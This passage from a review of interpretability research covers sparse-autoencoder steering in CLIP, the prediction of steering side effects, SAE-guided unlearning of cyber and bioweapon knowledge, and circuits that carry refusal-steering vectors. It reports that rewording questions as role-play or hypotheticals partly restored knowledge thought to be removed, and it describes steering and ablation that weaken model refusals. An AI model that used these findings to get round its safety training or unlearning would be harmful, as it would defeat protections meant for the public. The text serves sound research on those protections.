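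x + α(x − b) − αε.

The second term exaggerates whatever distinguishes the image from the average, which b approximates. The third term is unwanted and comes from the SAE's failure to reproduce x. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures this failure as the squared length of ε divided by the squared length of x's deviation from the average. The unwanted term is therefore about √FVU times as large as the wanted one. With one general SAE, the FVU was about 0.21 on the everyday images of CIFAR-100, which makes the unwanted term roughly 0.46 times the size of the wanted one. On CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, the FVU was 1.93, which makes it roughly 1.4 times the size.

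The researchers then added a gate that skips steering when an image's FVU is too high. They set the threshold so that 90% of the calibration images would pass. The table shows accuracy for one version of CLIP. "Own SAE" means an SAE trained on unlabeled images from the same dataset.

| Images | No steering | Own SAE | General SAE | General SAE, gated | Images steered with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
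| CIFAR-100 | 61.1% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 51.8% | 52.7% | 48.8% | 51.8% | 0% |
| Aircraft | 24.9% | 27.7% | 18.6% | 24.9% | 0% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.8% | 54.8% | 45.8% | 51.8% | 0.1% |
| Food101 | 80.7% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 80.7% | 0% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.6% | 34.7% | 30.8% | 30.4% | 54.2% |

Steering with a poorly fitting SAE lowered accuracy on aircraft images by more than six points, while steering with an SAE trained on aircraft images raised it. The model and the steering method stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the quality of the SAE matters. The gate prevented the worst losses, mostly by switching steering off. It also prevented a small gain on food images, where steering helped despite high reconstruction error. On satellite images, it allowed steering in about half the cases and accuracy still fell, so an acceptable reconstruction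 does not guarantee safe steering.

Discarding the error also does harm. Replacing CLIP's final activation with its reconstruction, without steering, lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on CIFAR-100 and by 20.3 points on Tiny ImageNet, a more varied dataset.

However, FVU does not distinguish what the features leave out from what they wrongly add. If x is (3, 0) and the reconstruction is (2, 1), the error is (1, −1). The 1 is something the features left out and the −1 cancels something they wrongly added, but both count equally toward FVU.

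Chatzoudis and colleagues argue that useful features mostly exist and that choosing them is the harder problem. As evidence, they report a version of their steering method that uses the true labels to contrast the features of similar images that share a label with those of similar images that don't. It raised accuracy by up to 21 points. But steering with ordinary CLIP activations and the same labels did almost as well on CIFAR-100 (81.9% against 82.0%) and better on Tiny ImageNet (80.4% against 73.3%). So much of the gain seems to come from the labels, and the Tiny ImageNet result is consistent with the features leaving out useful information.

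### Predicting side effects before steering

A correctly labeled feature that does affect the output can still disturb other behaviors. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether cheap statistics reveal this in advance. For 300 features in each of four models, Duan added the feature's direction to the activation and measured two things:

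- Stability is how closely the change in the logits points the same way in different contexts (1 is perfectly consistent, apart from sign).
- Collateral spread is the number of features in a later layer that move by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

The predictors included how similar a feature's direction is to those of other features, how often it activates with them, and how strongly it directly affects the logits. If many later features respond to similar directions, steering along one of those directions will tend to change all of those features' activations.

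Duan fitted a model to some of the features, used it to rank the others, and compared those predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy in new contexts.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
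| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The ranking predicted both measures in GPT-2 small, only stability in Pythia, and only collateral spread in the two larger models, though the difference in Gemma was tiny. The best single predictor also changed from model to model. Someone using this method would therefore have to refit it for each model, and probably for each dictionary, since the advantage became less stable when Duan switched to a wider dictionary for Llama. Each group contained only 25 to 32 features.

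Collateral spread also doesn't measure damage directly. Duan didn't specify what each feature was supposed to do, so a later feature that carries the intended effect counts the same as one that serves an unrelated task. The statistic can indicate that a feature has broad effects, but not whether the feature is spurious or shared.

### Strength and collateral damage in unlearning

Unlearning with SAEs usually means suppressing the features that respond to a dangerous subject. The damage depends on which features are suppressed and how strongly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) show in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* that it can be severe. In an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, they pushed one feature associated with cyber threats in the negative direction at two strengths. In the table, the goal is low accuracy on the first test and high accuracy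 on the others, including GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

| Method | WMDP Cyber | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.6% | 56.8% | 49.2% | 43.8% |
| One feature, strength −200 | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0% | 0% |
| One feature, strength −500 | 27.1% | 25.1% | 0% | 0% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| SSPU, guided by SAE features | 23.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 42.1% |

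At −500, the model answered MMLU's four-option questions no better than chance, so its low score on WMDP Cyber is hardly evidence of selective forgetting. Even a feature with a perfectly accurate label could cause the same collapse at this strength, so collateral damage at high strength doesn't show whether including the feature was a mistake.

The need for such strength may be a sign of omissions. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Farrell and colleagues, in which setting features to zero was ineffective for unlearning and changing several at once caused more side effects than RMU. If the chosen features carried all the knowledge, zeroing them should have been enough. The single-feature intervention also failed when the researchers disguised the questions as role-play, stories or hypothetical cases. At strength −200, accuracy rose from 29.9% to between 33% and 42%, even though the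 intervention doesn't depend on the wording. The model must have had another way to answer that blocking the one feature left open.

SSPU trains the weights instead. It uses the directions of 1,024 features to confine most of the weight changes to a subspace associated with the subject, and it pushes activations on the forget set toward directions that are inactive there. It did far less damage than steering one feature, but the two methods differ in the number of features, whether they change the weights, and whether they train the model to preserve other text. RMU, which uses no SAE, is the closer comparison. SSPU forgot 3.2 points more than RMU and did slightly better on two of the three other tests, so the features seem to have helped modestly.

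*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) also builds the suppression into the weights. It selects features that are active on more tokens of the target text than of harmless text from the same field, then keeps those whose total activation is also much higher on the target text. It then trains a LoRA adapter to suppress these features on the target text while keeping the model's activations on harmless text close to the original.

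For biological weapons, CRISP lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the target questions from 68.3% to 30.9%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 76.8% to 74.1%. RMU lowered the two accuracies to 34.5% and 67.8%. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on the target questions was slightly higher after CRISP than after RMU (29.7% against 27.8%), but so was accuracy on ordinary biology (54.5% against 48.8%). The differences were smaller for cyberattacks. Multiple-choice scores also don't capture all the damage, since Llama's fluency when writing about biological topics fell from 1.24 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 2.

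Across 200 settings for each method, CRISP generally preserved more ordinary biology knowledge for a given amount of forgetting. Its advantage over single-feature steering is plausible because it silences features only on the target text, whereas steering applies a constant push that also affects math problems. It isn't clear how much the choice of features contributes, because the training also protects harmless text directly. Running the same training with randomly chosen features would help to clarify this. The loss also penalizes only what the SAE captures, so some of the knowledge could in principle remain in the reconstruction error. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some information may remain and leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

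Two features that CRISP selected in Gemma show that a label isn't always enough to tell which error someone has made. Their public labels concern flowers and financial crises, so a person reviewing the features, as in SHIFT, would probably have struck both off the list as spurious. But the first feature was also active on texts about viral replication, and the second on texts about poisoning and terrorism. If the labels are just incomplete, striking the features off would be an omission error. If each feature combines two concepts, it is a shared component, and suppressing it everywhere could also damage the model's knowledge of flowers or financial crises.

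## How much of a refusal-steering effect a small circuit carries

Suppressing a few SAE features can fail because the model has other ways to reach the same answer. Steering that adds a signal might be less affected by omissions in an explanation, since the signal may need only some of the available connections. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, measured how many connections carry such a signal from where it enters the network to the output. They studied refusal, in which a model declines a request.

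### From a steering vector to a circuit

A steering vector is a direction that researchers compute from examples, without needing an SAE's dictionary. As *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains, the simplest method subtracts the model's activations on one prompt, such as "Hate", from its activations on a contrasting one, such as "Love". Averaging over many examples makes the vector more reliable. If h is the activation at the chosen layer and s is the vector, the model continues with

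h′ = h + αs.

A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative α weakens it. Cheng and colleagues added the vector at every token of the prompt and the response.

Circuit studies usually compare two prompts. Here the prompt stays the same, and the two runs differ only in the vector. The steered model serves as the full model M, and the unsteered model serves as the empty circuit ∅. For a circuit C,

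faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit of the steered model's preferred next token minus the logit of the unsteered model's. The researchers averaged this over the positions where the two preferences differ. If m is −4 without steering, 6 with steering and 4.5 when only the circuit carries the change, faithfulness is 8.5/10, or 0.85.

Connections outside the circuit keep their values from the unsteered run on the same prompt, which disrupts the model less than ordinary ablation does. The circuit therefore explains how the added signal spreads, which may differ from how the model normally produces a refusal.

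To build a circuit of n connections, the researchers scored every connection with EAP-IG and took the n highest-scoring ones. They then discarded any that did not lie on a path from the steering layer to the output. If fewer than n remained, they added the next-highest-scoring connection and repeated the check.

### The size of the circuits

Cheng and colleagues counted a circuit as faithful if it scored at least 0.85. The last two columns of the table follow from their breakdown of where the connections lead.

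| Model | Connections available | Connections needed | Share of all connections | Share excluding those into queries and keys | Share of those into the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% | 30% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% | 27% | 81% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% | 25% | 94% |

A circuit with about a tenth of the connections keeps most of the refusal-steering effect. The fraction is this small partly because the researchers count connections into the queries and keys of attention heads, which make up 69% to 81% of the total, and few of those matter. The circuits contain between a quarter and a third of the other connections.

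The researchers also tested each circuit's complement, which contains every connection outside the circuit. The complements had near-zero faithfulness at all sizes, which the researchers take as evidence that the circuits are complete. In Gemma and Llama, random circuits twice as large as the faithful ones had faithfulness below 10%.

These controls show that the selected connections matter, but they are weak tests for backup routes. Gemma's circuit contains about 92 of the 100 connections into the output, so its complement has only about eight. A strong backup route in the middle of the network could hardly reach the output through so few connections. The random circuits have a similar problem, because they include only about a fifth of the output connections. A fairer control would keep all the output connections and choose the others at random.

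Faithfulness also has the general weaknesses discussed earlier. This study measured it while feeding the model a finished response token by token, so the scores don't show that the small circuit alone would make the model write such a response.

### Which parts of attention carry the signal

An attention head's queries and keys determine where it attends, and its values determine what it copies from there. To separate these effects, Cheng and colleagues ran the model without steering at each step of generation, saved either the attention weights or the values, and inserted them into the steered run. Two further tests removed only the steering vector's direct contribution, one to the values and the other to the MLP inputs.

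The table shows how many percentage points of steering success each change cost, averaged over the three models.

| What the vector could no longer change | Steering toward refusal | Steering away from refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where heads attend | 6.3 | 11.3 | 8.8 |
| What heads copy | 66.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| What heads copy, direct effect only | 46.0 | 48.0 | 47.0 |
| MLP inputs, direct effect only | 46.3 | 44.0 | 45.2 |

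An explanation of this steering effect could therefore leave out the attention patterns at little cost, but not the values or the MLPs.

Attention patterns play a small role probably in part because the set-up adds the same vector, s, at every token. A head's attention weights sum to 1, so a head that gives one token a weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3 picks up 0.7s + 0.3s = s. Any other weights would give the same result, apart from the rescaling that the model applies at each token. Cheng and colleagues' derivation shows that each head turns s into its own fixed direction, whatever the prompt. In Gemma, one head's direction promoted words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding". Another head suppressed such words, so part of the network counteracted the steering.

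Other kinds of steering act through different parts of the model. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) examines transformers that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. On one task, the unsteered model got none of 256 answers right, steering raised this to 251, and copying only the steered attention patterns into an unsteered run gave 248. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that vectors added to the queries redirect attention, and attributes the loss of general ability to this side effect. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a vector trained to improve reasoning acted almost entirely through an MLP.

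A component that is safe to omit for refusal may thus be essential for another behavior. Cheng and colleagues tested only refusal, at one layer in each model, and their largest model has 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether larger models pass the signal through a similar share of their connections.

### Circuits for different steering vectors

The circuits changed little when the researchers obtained the vector differently. For Gemma and Llama, they trained one vector to make responses showing the desired behavior more likely, and another to make the model prefer such responses to contrasting ones. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42 (1 means the same direction).

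Overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the size of the smaller circuit. Whenever a smaller circuit was compared with a larger one, the overlap was about 90% or more. The largest circuits contained about 14% of all connections, so chance would give an overlap of about 14% with them. Using one vector's circuit to carry another vector's signal also preserved most of the faithfulness.

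This makes it less likely that the circuits are artifacts of one vector. The three vectors aren't fully independent, though, because they all enter at the same layer and some of the responses used to train the later two came from the model while the original vector was steering it.

### Removing entries from the vector

A steering vector has thousands of entries, and an explanation can omit some of those too. Cheng and colleagues estimated how strongly each entry affected the output per unit of its size, then set the entries with low estimates to zero. Averaged over the vectors, most of the effect remained after they removed about 85% of the entries in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen.

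The next table covers the vector computed from average activations. It shows the shortened vector's effect as a percentage of the full vector's effect, so a value above 100% means the shortened vector did slightly better.

| Model | Entries removed | Effect left, toward refusal | Effect left, away from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.7% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 94.9% | 93% | 75% |
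| Gemma 2 2B | 97.8% | 60% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.5% | 102% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.3% | 12% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87.8% | 102% | 96% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 97.0% | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 99.4% | 4% | 57% |

The choice of entries matters. When the researchers removed a random 83.7% of the entries in Gemma's steering vector, only 12% of the effect toward refusal and 15% of the effect away from it remained. But removing a random 40% weakened the effect only a little, which suggests that the vector carries the signal redundantly.

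Omitting entries made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which the success rates don't measure. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Gemma's perplexity was 12.8 without steering, 17.6 with the full vector and 20.1 with 83.7% of the vector's entries removed. Perplexity also rose in the other two models at the smallest removals in the table, from 15.8 to 17.4 in Llama and from 11.5 to 13.2 in Qwen. This is surprising, because a shortened vector changes the activations less. Perhaps some of the omitted entries had been offsetting side effects of the remaining ones, but the researchers did not test this.

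Including the wrong components in an intervention can also do harm. *IDEEA* (2026) describes steering at individual attention heads, many of which carry no detectable information about the target concept. Adding a vector at those heads adds noise and lowers general performance without producing the intended change. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), steering randomly selected units of Gemma 2 9B was still useful, but it scored 79.08, compared with 83.96 for deliberately selected units.

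### Adding a signal and removing a capability

The invented model with the backup G suggested that adding a signal should tolerate more omissions than removing a capability. Adding a signal requires only enough working routes to change the output, while removing a capability requires closing every route. Cheng and colleagues do not make this argument, so applying it to their results is an inference.

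Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) draw a related distinction in *How to use and interpret activation patching* between activations sufficient to restore a behavior and those necessary to maintain it. In their hypothetical network, an attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". Restoring the neuron's output restores the prediction, even if an explanation omits the head. Disabling either the head or the neuron removes the prediction, so an incomplete explanation is also enough for removal, as in the AND structures described earlier. Restoration and removal differ in this respect only when the network has parallel routes to the behavior.

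The refusal results support a modest version of the argument. The signal still worked without one weak route, the attention patterns. But removing its direct effect on either the values or the MLPs reduced steering by about 45 points, so the signal needed both of these routes to work well.

The study has no test of removal to compare with this. Steering away from refusal also adds a vector, with the opposite sign, and leaves the model's weights intact. Neither direction of steering consistently tolerated omissions better. As more entries were omitted, steering away from refusal weakened first in Gemma, while steering toward it collapsed first in Llama.

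Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, come closer to the comparison by both adding directions to the activations and ablating them. For refusals that result from safety training, one direction was enough for either method. The expected asymmetry appeared only when an instruction told the model to refuse everything. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding more than about three directions brought little further gain, but ablating as many as five did not suppress the refusals. In a Qwen model, ablation also made the text less coherent.

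Even suppressing refusal doesn't always require a complete list of components. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, found that intervening on 28% to 48% of the relevant components reproduced most of the effect. In two of their four models, the remaining components alone could produce part of the effect, which they interpret as redundancy.

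Some evidence conflicts with this. *Gradient Atoms* (2026) tested five directions derived from training gradients. All five could suppress their behavior almost completely, but only two could amplify it substantially. The paper suggests that suppression may need to disrupt only one pathway, while amplification has to overcome competing ones. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports that intervening on random sets of features removed the original answer in 74% to 88% of cases in most subject areas, but almost never produced the intended new answer.

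These results concern whether an answer appears, and suppressing an answer is easier than removing a capability. Breaking one necessary link can stop an answer on a given prompt, and random damage may do that as well as an intervention guided by a good explanation. Removing a capability also requires that other prompts and later training cannot restore it. The relevant routes then include ones that were inactive during the original test, like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups usually restore only part of what an ablation removes, about 70% in the original work on the Hydra effect. An intervention that omits the backups could therefore look partly successful while leaving most of the behavior in place.
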